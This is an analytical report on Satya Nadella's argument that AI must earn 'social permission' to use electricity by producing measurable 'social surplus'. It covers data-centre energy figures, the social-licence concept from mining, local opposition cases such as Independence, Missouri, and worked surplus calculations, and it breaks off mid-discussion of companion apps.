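# Social permission and social surplus as conditions for AI's energy use

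## The claim that AI must justify its electricity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that use large amounts of electricity. Since 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has argued that the public will let AI have this electricity only if AI produces benefits that countries and communities can measure. His argument combines the ideas of social permission and social surplus. Social permission is the public's tolerance of an activity, which people can withdraw even if the activity is legal. Social surplus is an economist's measure of what an activity is worth to society as a whole, calculated as the gains to a good's users and sellers minus the costs to everyone else.

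### How Nadella has stated the claim

Nadella's first test for AI was economic growth and did not involve electricity. In *Satya Nadella*, an interview from early 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, might grow tenfold in about four years. Nadella replied that economic growth would have to come first. His benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year, and he dismissed companies' announcements that they have reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He thought the big winners would be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies.

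On 17 June 2025 Nadella applied the test to energy in a talk at AI Startup School, an event in San Francisco that the start-up investor Y Combinator ran for young founders. Y Combinator later released the talk as a podcast episode, *Satya Nadella*. In a clip he posted on LinkedIn, he called it a lesson of history that "you better have social permission to use energy", though he did not say which history he meant. If the industry is not creating "economic surplus as measured by countries and communities", he said, it cannot consume energy. He said his colleagues were all asking how to produce more power, but the real question for the next five years was whether AI products would create enough value to show up in ordinary statistics. As a modest example, he said AI might shorten the two or three months that a borrower waits for a mortgage decision. It might also write up hospital discharges,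 which he expected to save enough time and money to cover the cost of the AI.

A few months later, Nadella told Mathias Döpfner, who runs the German media group Axel Springer, that his industry "needs to earn the social permission to consume energy". *Microsoft's Nadella* (2025) reported the interview in Politico, which Axel Springer owns. Nadella played down AI's immediate effect on power consumption but conceded that data centres were putting a lot of pressure on the grid. He thought the public would accept this pressure only in return for growth that spreads broadly through the economy. This condition was stricter than the one he had set in June, because a large surplus that went to only a handful of firms would not meet it. Politico reported his remarks alongside the American elections of November 2025, in which several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres' use of energy.

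The best-known statement of this claim dates from 20 January 2026, when Nadella spoke with Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), Nadella described AI's output as tokens, the small units of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces and that companies use to measure and sell its use. He said there would be surplus everywhere if firms and countries could use tokens to raise productivity. Fink found the word "surplus" alarming and asked, "Does surplus mean fewer workers?" He then asked how AI would spread across countries and people, and Nadella answered that question instead. He said AI had to change outcomes in health, education, public administration and businesses of all sizes, or the industry would "quickly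 lose even the social permission" to turn energy, a scarce resource, into tokens.

Fink's question about workers therefore got no direct answer. It matters because a firm that produces the same output with half its staff may add to measured surplus while giving the public a reason to withdraw its tolerance. Nadella came closer to answering it in June 2026, when he warned that the public would not put up with companies presenting AI as a way to eliminate jobs, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*. He still spoke then of "the hard work in earning the social permission", as quoted in Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says AI should benefit everyone*.

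### How much electricity is at stake

Data centres' electricity use is reported in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household electricity bills. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech’s Climate Strategists Feeling Strain of AI Power Needs* (2025) reports that a gigawatt of power can supply nearly 750,000 American homes. A gigawatt running all year delivers 8.76 TWh, so one TWh supplies roughly 85,000 American homes for a year.

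The standard figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data and advises governments. Its 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* put the consumption of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, about as much as 41 million American homes use. It projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported a newer IEA projection of roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, in a scenario that follows governments' stated policies.

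These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, stream films or run company payrolls. AI accounts for only part of them, but its electricity use is growing much faster. Data centres' demand rose by 17% in 2025, against 3% for electricity as a whole, according to the IEA's news release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand at sites built mainly for AI rose by 50%, and the IEA expects these sites to triple their consumption by 2030. Both this projection and the projected doubling for all data centres assume slower growth than in 2025, at about 25% and 14% a year. The IEA attributes the slowdown to shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections, and says demand could exceed its projections after 2030.

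Better technology has not solved the problem, because people have moved on to uses that take more energy. The IEA estimates that the energy an AI model needs for a given task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time. If AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. But generating video, reasoning at length, or running an agent (an AI system that carries out many-step tasks on its own) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

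How far efficiency gains can offset AI's growing energy use depends on the mix of simple and long queries. Microsoft, summarising a 2026 study by Oviedo and colleagues in the journal *Joule*, reported that efficiency gains would still cut total energy use by more than half if one query in ten were a long task needing over ten times the tokens. If energy use is roughly proportional to tokens, and one query in ten uses ten times as many as a simple one, the average query uses 1.9 times as much energy as a simple one. If the long queries use a thousand times as much energy, which the IEA regards as possible, the average rises to about a hundred times, and the savings Microsoft described would fall far short of offsetting the increase.

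Cheaper tokens also encourage more use, as Nadella himself said in Patel's interview. The interview touched on Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption because demand grows faster than efficiency. At Davos, Nadella said the price of tokens was halving about every three months. Engineering alone is therefore unlikely to resolve the electricity question, although how large it becomes is very uncertain.

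### The argument in four premises

Nadella has never laid his claim out as a formal argument. Assembled from his statements, it runs as follows.

1. AI uses scarce electricity, and so imposes costs on other people.
2. A use of this kind lasts only while the public tolerates it.
3. The public tolerates it only if it sees enough benefit.
4. The benefit that counts is social surplus, which countries and communities can measure.

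Conclusion: AI must produce measurable social surplus to keep its access to electricity.

The costs in premise 1 are what economists call external costs, which an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and which its price does not include. Higher bills for other customers may be one example and pollution another. If the companies paid all such costs themselves, the public would have much less to tolerate and the argument would lose most of its force. Microsoft moved in this direction in January 2026, when it promised to pay enough for its power that household rates would not rise, as Peers reported in *Microsoft's Proactive Data Center Promises*.

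Premise 2 needs some mechanism by which public displeasure turns into a lack of electricity, and the obvious one is government. At Davos, Nadella said that in most countries the state drives the development of the grid. He said companies can generate some of their own power on site, as they do in the United States, but he did not think this could scale in the long run. The IEA's findings partly support him. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but found that most operators would still rather connect to the grid. An industry that needs the grid depends on the officials who approve connections, and therefore on the voters who elect them.

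In this argument, access to electricity requires public tolerance, tolerance requires visible benefit, and visible benefit requires measurable surplus. If all three claims hold, AI cannot keep its access without surplus, but surplus does not guarantee access. A country could gain a great deal from AI and its citizens could still block data centres because they dislike the noise or because the gains went elsewhere. Listeners can easily mistake Nadella's "only if" for a promise that useful AI will get its power, which the premises do not support.

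The link between premises 3 and 4 is the weakest, because premise 3 concerns what the public sees and premise 4 concerns what statisticians can measure. People may not notice a real gain that is spread thinly, through slightly lower prices or shorter queues, and they may believe in a gain that does not exist. Politico reported that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund with more than $100 million, had started a project to persuade Americans that AI would bring growth and wellbeing. If such a campaign worked, it could win tolerance even without a surplus. The conclusion therefore also depends on perceived benefit tracking measured benefit over time.

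### A prediction and a duty

The word "must" in the conclusion could express a prediction that AI will lose access to electricity if it does not produce measurable surplus. It could also mean that AI companies have a duty to justify their electricity use by its benefits, whether or not anyone would stop them if they didn't.

Nadella's phrasing at Y Combinator and at Davos is mostly predictive. He said the industry "can't" consume energy, or will "lose" its permission. With Döpfner he said that the industry has to earn its permission by doing good in the world, which sounds more like a duty. All these statements also contain the practical advice that a company had better be useful if it wants to keep its electricity. This advice is distinct from the duty because it follows from the prediction and the company's own wishes. It would not apply to a company with a power supply that the public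 could not interfere with, but the duty still would.

Nadella's prediction can be tested against how people and governments behave. It would count against the prediction if data centres kept expanding for years in places where AI had brought no measurable gain. The test is hard to apply, however, because Nadella has not said how much surplus is enough, and his timing ranges from "quickly" at Davos to the five years he mentioned in June 2025. On the day of the Davos talk, Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet*, reported a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies said they had got nothing from AI, and only 10% to 12% reported benefits to revenue or costs. Data centres' electricity use had just grown by 17% in a year. Permission evidently does not vanish as soon as the benefits are late, but this is compatible with a slower version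 of the prediction, and company returns are only one part of social surplus.

Polls and votes have much less bearing on the duty, because the public may tolerate a harmful use of electricity it knows little about, or refuse a use that would have benefited it. The duty needs a moral premise in place of premises 2 and 3, roughly that anyone who takes a scarce resource and leaves others with part of the cost owes them a benefit that makes it worthwhile. A critic can ask why AI companies should owe this when nobody asks the owner of a heated swimming pool to justify its social value. The usual answer is that the owner pays for the power and owes nothing more. This answer works for AI too, except where the price leaves out costs that fall on others. The duty is therefore only as strong as the evidence for those external costs, and it would apply equally to other heavy users of electricity.

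### The IEA's narrower version

The IEA has reached a similar view. Its 2026 report lists social acceptability as a growing problem for data centres, alongside the shortage of memory chips and the strain on planning systems, and describes communities pushing back against projects. It ends by stating that "social acceptability will hinge on demonstrating AI's benefits". The sentence refers specifically to benefits for energy systems, namely affordable, secure and sustainable power, including at the local level.

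The IEA's test is different from Nadella's. If AI sped up drug trials and raised office productivity while electricity bills near the data centres went up, Nadella could count that as a success, but by the IEA's standard the industry would have failed with the people whose acceptance it needs. The IEA has in mind uses such as software that monitors transformers to prevent outages or lets a grid carry more power over existing lines. Few of these gains have arrived at scale. The agency reported that energy companies are not yet taking full advantage of AI, and those it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier.

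The IEA is a useful second source because it does not sell AI, but its evidence is weaker than the confident "will hinge" suggests. It cites surveys in which people worry about AI's effects on jobs, the economy and the environment. The surveys are evidence of concern, but not that demonstrating benefits, in the energy system or elsewhere, would relieve it. The amount of electricity AI uses cannot explain the concern, since the IEA judged AI's demand too small to lift the energy sector as a whole. According to the IEA, data centres stand out because they are large, are built quickly and cluster in a few places, where they can force new spending on power plants and lines.

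### Nadella's interest in the claim

Nadella has a commercial interest in the theory that AI keeps its electricity by being used more widely, in more industries and countries, because Microsoft sells AI to all of them. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* notes that Microsoft has tens of billions of dollars invested in OpenAI and has built its own AI assistant, Copilot, into its office software. In late 2025 Nadella said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was electricity rather than the supply of chips, because it lacked buildings ready to plug the chips into. According to GMX's *Microsoft CEO says there isn’t enough power to fuel AI data centers*, Microsoft had slowed or paused several early-stage projects. At Davos he said that about half of Microsoft's capital spending goes outside the United States, and that demand there depends on local surplus.

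The reply is that a Microsoft executive's motive does not make his claim false. Other people can check each of the four premises, which concern who bears the costs of data centres, how governments have treated unpopular industries, what voters want in return, and what AI is worth. His interest does make his word alone less convincing, and he has relied on it a good deal, since in all three statements of the claim he said he was confident that the benefits would come. But he has also publicly committed to a test that his own company could fail, and has admitted to Döpfner that data centres strain the grid. A purely promotional message would more likely have left both out.

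Nadella's interest shows more in what his argument leaves out. Companies could also keep the public's tolerance by using less electricity or by compensating the people who bear the costs. Microsoft's promise on household rates shows that it takes compensation seriously, but when Nadella states the claim, the remedy he offers is nearly always more AI, used more widely. Measuring the benefit by social surplus also favours the industry, because social surplus includes sellers' gains as well as users' gains. Microsoft's own profits would therefore count towards the benefit that justifies its electricity use.

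## What social permission is

Nadella uses the phrase "social permission" without defining it. It can be understood as the public's tolerance of an activity, which is weaker than approval. A resident who dislikes a nearby data centre but does nothing about it still tolerates it. Applying this definition to AI's electricity use means specifying who tolerates what, and what they can do if they stop tolerating it.

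| Who grants permission | What they tolerate | How they withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Host towns and counties | A data centre on local land, often with tax breaks | Refuse zoning approval, or pass a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on approvals) |
| Voters | Officials who approve data centres | Vote them out, or recall them before their term ends |
| Ratepayers (a utility's customers) | Sharing a grid with very large users | Press regulators for a large-load tariff, a special rate and contract meant to keep those users' costs off other bills |
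| Legislators | The industry's existing legal terms | Repeal its tax breaks, add new duties or halt construction |

By August 2026, moratoria were appearing in cities and counties across the United States, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's review of the disputes, *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026). That month, Stan's *Big Tech’s charm offensive to get data centres built* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that local opposition had stalled $130 billion of American projects in three months.

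A stalled data centre project may still go ahead. People can turn against a project and fail to stop it, so it can lose social permission and still get electricity. Nadella's prediction will come true only if projects lose both.

### Permits, demand, consent and legitimacy

Social permission has no document or date, unlike a legal permit, which an official issues under written rules. Those rules usually also protect the permit holder if the public changes its mind, but social permission offers no such protection.

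Market demand comes from customers, who may live far from the data centre that serves them. Mining companies learned that demand does not make an industry welcome. According to Owen and Kemp's *Interlude*, demand for minerals stayed strong for decades while the industry was so unpopular that public outrage threatened mines around the world.

Informed consent is a stricter standard than social permission. People give it in advance, knowing what a company proposes and free to refuse, so they cannot consent to a data centre that nobody has told them about, though they can tolerate one. In mining, it is called free, prior and informed consent, and it applies mainly to projects on Indigenous peoples' land. Owen and Kemp, in *'Free prior and informed consent', social complexity and the mining industry*, note that this standard raises the demands on companies at a time when many still struggle with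 the basics of social responsibility.

Political legitimacy concerns a government's right to decide. A resident may accept that the city council was entitled to approve a data centre and still campaign to get rid of it.

### The older idea of a social licence

Nadella's phrase resembles an older one, the social licence to operate, which is usually credited to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold-mining company Placer Dome. In 1996 a waste dam failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines and buried a village in mud. The following year Cooney told World Bank officials that mining companies needed a social licence. According to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, he meant that companies face two approval processes, one for a government permit and one for the support of local communities and their allies. Without that support,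 companies can get stuck in lawsuits and never start building.

*Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (Vanclay, 2026) draws on a search of old newspapers, theses and speeches to establish that Cooney did not invent the phrase. A doctoral student in education used it in a May 1996 thesis, and a Shell director used it in a speech that June. Neither explained it, which suggests their audiences already knew it. A British inquiry into the future of companies had used "licence to operate" in the same sense between 1993 and 1995. Its director, Mark Goyder, told Vanclay he had heard the idea in 1992 from a former BP executive, who described it as common in the extractive industries.

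Two of the early uses of the term that Vanclay found closely anticipate Nadella's. In August 1996 Don Argus, the head of National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence, which he said depended on trust, reputation and whether people thought the banks were "adding real value to communities". Goyder, writing in 1993, described a mechanism that Nadella leaves vague, in which a community that is unhappy with business may decide, through its government, to regulate it. He also warned that the conduct of business as a whole would affect each company's licence. Most later writers apply the term to a single project or company, whereas Nadella applies it to an entire industry. If Goyder was right, an AI company that treats its neighbours well could still lose its permission because of what its rivals do.

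### Levels of acceptance and how to measure them

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, divided the social licence into four levels. At the lowest, the community withholds or withdraws the licence. The second level, acceptance, requires legitimacy in the community's eyes, which the company earns by following local norms. The third, approval, also requires credibility, which the company usually earns by negotiating formal commitments and keeping them. At the highest level, psychological identification, people trust the company so fully that they see the project as partly their own. Social permission in Nadella's sense requires only acceptance, and perhaps only grudging acceptance.

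Boutilier and Thomson recount in *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* that the levels came out of a study of how far people accepted one mine over 15 years. The two consultants then asked representatives of the groups around that mine to rate their agreement with about two dozen statements on a five-point scale. In *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier (2017) extended the method to mining and infrastructure projects in several countries. He cut the list to 12 statements using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which answers rise and fall together. He checked the results against qualitative judgements of each project's licence, and against whether the scores helped companies design strategies that lowered their political risk.

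Vanclay thinks nobody should measure a social licence, because it is a metaphor for a changing relationship that a single survey cannot capture. This seems too strict, since repeated surveys could follow the changes. Deciding whose answers count is a more serious problem. *Social licence, power imbalances and levels of consciousness* describes the hamlet of Cambridge Bay in northern Canada, where a diamond company and an Inuit organisation negotiated an agreement in 2004. An average score would have hidden that acceptance of mining there was uneven and reflected unequal decision-making power.

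### The charge that the licence serves companies

Owen and Kemp (2013) argue in *Social licence and mining* that the social licence emerged as the mining industry's response to its opponents. They find the idea closely tied to the industry's instinct for survival in *Breaking New Ground*, a landmark 2002 report that portrayed a distrusted industry under threat. They grant that the idea raised the profile of social issues in mining, but they think it never offered a shared plan for development or a way to regain the confidence of communities affected by mining. In their view, companies would first have to stop treating other people's expectations mainly as a risk to themselves.

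A company that thinks about risk will look for the least it can do to stop the protests, which may be much less than it owes. In Boutilier's own test of his measure, lower risk to the project counted as a success, which gives the criticism some support. The criticism also applies to Nadella, whose warnings are about what the industry could lose.

Others object that the term is too vague to be useful. *The Three Pitfalls of Social Licence*, published by the Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the term has no official definition and does not appear in Canadian law. According to *The Social Licence to Operate* (2023), companies use the term to make their conduct look ethical, while activists use it to demand that the same companies shut down. Governments and residents cannot tell who issues the licence or when a company has lost it.

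Defenders reply that bad use does not discredit the idea. Vanclay stresses that communities grant the licence and that companies cannot simply claim it. He adds that obvious protest shows that a licence is missing, but a lack of protest does not show that a company has one. Boutilier, in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, blames the confusion on writers who assume different balances of power between those who grant the licence and those who seek it. On his account, some companies need a licence and others do not. *Social licence* reports that Gunningham and colleagues, who studied pulp and paper mills, defined the licence as the demands that neighbourhoods, environmental groups and others in civil society place on a business. A more practical defence is that such demands can push a company beyond what the law requires, even if it responds only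 out of self-interest.

These replies show that the term has content, but they do not make tolerance a moral standard. *The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023) separates accounts that treat the licence as a fact about what people accept from accounts that give it moral force. The chapter argues that the moral version does not follow easily from the factual one, though both advocates and critics tend to assume it does. Social permission, as this report defines it, is a fact about what people accept, so it belongs to Nadella's prediction and not to the duty.

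### Three test cases

A data centre in Independence, Missouri, has official approval but many opponents. In March 2026, after a meeting of more than five and a half hours, the city council approved a 90% tax abatement for Nebius, a Dutch company that builds computing infrastructure for AI. KCUR's *Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center* (2026) put the abatement's value at $6.26 billion over 20 years. Opponents sued to force a public vote on the tax breaks, but a county judge ruled against them (Palmer, *Court rules in favor of Independence*).

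Voters also responded through elections. Five council members had supported the project and two had opposed it. In April, two of the five supporters lost elections, one for the council and one for mayor. On 1 September, 68% of voters in the First District chose to recall a third supporter, John Perkins, the first council member in the city's history to be recalled. KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026) gives a total of 1,650 votes, so only about 1,120 people voted to remove him. A Facebook group opposing the project had more than 100,000 members, about as many as the city has residents, but people anywhere can join.

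Nebius therefore had permission from the council that voted in March but not from the First District's voters, who could remove Perkins but could not undo his vote. Construction was already under way. The city did withdraw permission for later projects. *‘A good start’* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in July the council unanimously passed a 180-day moratorium on new data centres. Perkins objected that disagreement over one issue should not be enough to unseat a councillor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*. Still, officials in other towns now know that approving a data centre can end a career, so the recall may do more to stop future projects than it did to stop this one. Recalls are not easy, however. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Anti-Data Center Group Fails to Recall Councilman Joe Self* (2026) reports that the city clerk in San Angelo,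 Texas, certified a recall petition against another councillor as insufficient.

A court could still have stopped Nebius's project. Peters (2026), in *Hearing set for October 22 on temporary restraining order*, reported that a judge would hear a motion to halt it, along with the defendants' motion to dismiss the case. Courts sometimes grant such requests. In May 2026 a Minnesota judge stopped work on a data centre in Pine Island until the court could hear a lawsuit over its environmental review, according to MPR News' *Judge halts construction of Pine Island’s hyperscale data center* (2026). Tech Policy Press notes in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* that the data centre already had its conditional use permit. But an environmental group had sued over whether the city had studied the project properly, so public hostility matters in such a case only because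 it leads someone to sue.

A person can use a chatbot every day and still refuse AI companies her permission by voting against data centres, without contradicting herself. Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, attributes the backlash both to frustration with how companies build data centres and to distrust of the technology they power. The chatbot user may feel only the frustration. She also loses very little by voting no, because her chatbot probably runs in a data centre somewhere else. Every town can reason the same way and keep its chatbots while refusing a data centre, as long as another town accepts one.

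If she cancelled her subscription, the company would lose some revenue but keep its social permission. Only the electorate she belongs to can withdraw that permission, by electing different officials or, as in some places in November 2026, through a ballot measure. She already sees the benefit of AI, so Nadella's remedy of making it more useful might not change her vote.

Finally, a data centre might have its own power plant and no connection to the grid. It would buy nothing from the utility, so it would not need the tolerance of ratepayers, and a large-load tariff would not apply to it. Its neighbours would still have to live beside both a data centre and a power plant. The town could refuse zoning approval, regulators could refuse an air-pollution permit if the plant burned gas, and the legislature could change the law. Private generation can even add to the grievances. The petition *Stop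 the Massive Nebius Data Center in Independence, MO* complains that the project would need a new private power plant and that officials had not said what would fuel it. It puts the site's demand at up to 800 megawatts, roughly what 600,000 American homes use. A plant in a remote area might have hardly any neighbours to satisfy, but it would still depend on the legislature leaving it alone.

### Whether society can give permission

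In all these cases, particular bodies can refuse within their own powers, but none can accept on behalf of the rest. Society as a whole has no procedure for giving permission, and the nearest equivalent is a decision by a national government. The Trump administration has made data centres a national priority and told agencies to speed up their permits, as Arnold & Porter describe, but local moratoria have still spread. A national decision would count for more in a country where the central government controls land and grid connections. Some governments now ask for evidence of economic benefit before they allocate power.

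It makes more sense to define social permission by people's attitudes than by the mere absence of a veto. Those attitudes affect a project through the bodies that can veto it, so "society" is shorthand for whichever people can influence such a body. The absence of a veto is easier to check, but by that definition Independence has given its permission, since nobody with the power to stop Nebius had done so by September. Social permission would then add nothing to the idea of a legal permit, and the moratorium and the recall would remain unexplained.

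Some people harmed by a company have no veto over its projects. In the 1990s the Australian mining company BHP admitted that it had failed to listen to the communities along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea that were most harmed by sediment from its mine. People from the region spoke against BHP during a two-year public review of its plans for a diamond mine in Canada, according to an article that Vanclay quotes, but the company still got its licence. They had a serious grievance but no veto in Canada. If a company considers only whether it will lose permission, it has little reason to attend to people in that position, however much it harms them.

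## What social surplus is

Social surplus, unlike social permission, is an amount of money. Nadella did not invent the term. A University of Queensland textbook uses it for the quantity governments examine when weighing the costs and benefits of a public project.

### The formula

The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), explains the parts of the sum in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would pay for a good minus what they do pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a consumer surplus of $10. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus what it costs them to supply the good. External costs, which the price leaves out, include the harm that smoke from a power station does to nearby households. Together they give:

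Social surplus = consumer surplus + producer surplus − external costs

Suppose that an AI service has the following yearly figures, all of them invented.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| What the service is worth to its users | 5.0 |
| What users pay for it | 3.0 |
| What it costs to run, electricity included | 2.2 |
| What it costs other people | 0.1 |

Consumer surplus is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. Producer surplus is 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8. Social surplus is 2.0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.7, or $2.7 billion.

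The $3.0 billion that users pay does not affect this total, because it is a cost to them and income to the company. Subtracting the costs of 2.2 and 0.1 from the value of 5.0 also gives 2.7. If the company charged $1 billion more and kept every customer, consumer surplus would fall to 1.0, producer surplus would rise to 1.8, and social surplus would stay the same. Economists call such a payment a transfer, because it moves money from one person to another without adding value. As Ning (2026) points out in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, a consumer's gain may not be a gain to society, because it may have come out of a seller's profit.

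The value to users doesn't appear on a bill, so economists have to estimate it, for example by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. The running cost excludes money already spent on building the data centre and training the model, so the $2.7 billion is a reason to keep running an existing service. Judging whether the service was worth building would require subtracting those earlier costs too.

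### Electricity that someone else wanted

The data centre's electricity might otherwise have gone to another customer, such as a foundry. Whether the foundry's loss counts as an extra cost in calculating social surplus depends on how the data centre got the power.

If buyers compete on price, the price the data centre pays already accounts for the foundry's loss. Economists count the cost of using a resource as the value of its best alternative use, and a competitive price reflects that value. Suppose power costs $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh, a thousand kilowatt-hours) and the foundry decides not to buy. The power was worth less than $100 per MWh to the foundry, so the data centre has paid more than the foundry lost. Subtracting the foundry's loss as well would count it twice. The data centre's demand may also raise the price for everyone who still buys power. Those buyers are worse off, but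 the extra money goes to electricity producers, so most of it is a transfer.

The result is different if a regulator fixes the price at $60 and the grid connects customers in the order in which they applied. The data centre applied first, so the foundry, which would have paid $100, has to wait. The company's accounts show a cost of $60 for power that was worth $100 to someone else, and the missing $40 is an external cost. If the service uses 3 million MWh a year (3 TWh), all of which would otherwise have gone to customers like the foundry, the external cost is $120 million, and social surplus falls from $2.7 billion to $2.58 billion.

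### Revenue, profit, GDP, productivity and jobs

Companies and governments usually report figures other than surplus, and these can rise while surplus falls. Revenue is one, because it counts only payments. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) simulated a content platform with and without AI-generated material. AI raised the platform's revenue by 14.4 units but social welfare by only 1.2. Most of the extra revenue was presumably money that would otherwise have gone to human creators, because the platform needed less of their work.

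A company can also lose money while creating social surplus. If the company in the example spent another $1.5 billion on training a model that turned out to be useless, it would report a loss of $0.7 billion. Society would still be $1.2 billion better off, because users would keep their $2.0 billion of consumer surplus.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians add the construction of a data centre to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a use for the building. Nadella recognised this at Davos, where, according to Digital Watch, he called growth from capital spending "a narrow point in time calculation" and said AI had to bring "local surplus". GDP can also understate surplus. Ruan notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) that the price of a plentiful digital good may approach zero even when its benefit is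 immense, so a free chatbot may add little to GDP however useful it is. The 10% growth that Nadella proposed as a benchmark in his interview with Patel is GDP growth, so it is a different test from surplus.

Productivity is output per hour of work or, more broadly, per combined unit of labour and capital. A marketing agency that uses AI to send three times as many emails with the same staff has become more productive. But if the recipients do not want the emails, the time they spend deleting them is an external cost, and social surplus may have fallen.

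Jobs count as a cost in social surplus, because people who work on one thing cannot work on another. If the AI company spent $0.3 billion a year hiring people it did not need, and they left work elsewhere worth that much, social surplus would fall to $2.4 billion. If they would otherwise have been idle, and their time was worth nothing to them, their wages would be a transfer and surplus would not change.

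AI companies also report how accurate their models are, and Ning's study gives a reason to distinguish accuracy from surplus too. In his simulated market, an AI agent chose between two sellers' subscriptions. It picked the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator and 69% of the time when it instead received the verified total price of each offer. But when Ning allowed for sellers adapting their prices and contract wording to the agent, the buyers' worst-case surplus was 53 units with verified prices and 33 with the calculator. This reversal is uncertain, because when he solved the sellers' game again on resampled data, the difference ranged from 13 units in favour of the calculator to 34 in favour of verified prices.

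### An AI that replaces paid staff

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which firms replace workers with AI. For illustration, it assumes that AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage and that workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. An employer that pays its staff $100 million a year could then replace them with AI for $30 million and save $70 million, ignoring the cost of fitting the AI into the business.

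How much of the $70 million is a gain depends on what the workers do next. If they quickly find other work worth $100 million, society gets that output on top of the old output and spends $30 million on the AI, so the whole saving is a gain. If they find work worth only $30 million and have no use for the rest of their time, their new output just covers the cost of the AI. The employer is $70 million richer, the workers are $70 million poorer, and surplus has not changed. If their new work is worth less than $30 million, surplus falls, although replacing them is still profitable. Fink asked at Davos whether surplus means fewer workers. By this reasoning, cutting staff adds to surplus only if the workers' time is worth more elsewhere than the AI costs.

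Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the outcome can be worse than a transfer. Workers who lose their income spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. A firm that automates keeps all its savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales. With the figures they use, each firm in an industry with very many firms automates at twice the rate that would maximise the firms' joint profits, so the owners lose too.

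Their total includes workers' pay and owners' profits but leaves out buyers. In the basic model, firms keep producing the same amount and sell it at lower prices, so buyers gain part of what owners lose. By the formula above, that part is a transfer. The argument would be stronger if firms responded to weak demand by producing less, which the basic model does not allow.

### Rivals who use AI to take each other's customers

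Suppose two insurers of equal size can each buy an AI sales tool for $10 million. Running the tool costs its maker $8 million per insurer. If only one insurer bought it, that insurer would take business worth $15 million in profit from the other. So both buy it, and their customers end up divided as before.

The insurers gain nothing from the tool, and it uses up $16 million of resources, so the social surplus is −$16 million. A researcher who asked each insurer what the tool was worth would instead calculate a surplus of $14 million. Each insurer would say $15 million, because it would lose that much without the tool, and the researcher would record $5 million of consumer surplus and $2 million of producer surplus on each of the two sales. This total leaves out the $15 million that each purchase takes from the rival. Subtracting that loss for both purchases gives the correct figure, $14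 million − $30 million = −$16 million.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a similar pattern in an extension of their model and call it the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Each firm expects better AI to win it a larger share of the market, but the gains cancel out when every firm uses it. Real sales tools may also do some good, for instance by matching customers with policies that suit them better.

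Social surplus can change when customers move between rivals that differ. Economists call this movement "business stealing", and many estimates of the social return to research treat it as a pure transfer. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) argues that it also has a welfare cost, equal to the rival's lost sales multiplied by the gap between its price and the cost of supplying one more unit. If an insurer charges $500 for a policy that costs it $400, each lost sale costs society $100, which the winner's margin may or may not offset. The fall in a rival's stock-market value does not measure this cost, because it also reflects price changes, which are transfers.

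### A companion app that users may regret

Consumer surplus rests on the assumption that what people will pay for a product shows how much it is worth to them. This assumption is doubtful for companion apps, in which users chat with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In the larger trial, people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a personal relationship and others avoided one. At first, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users also grew sadder about parting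 from the AI, and more so if it sought a relationship. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental and social health.

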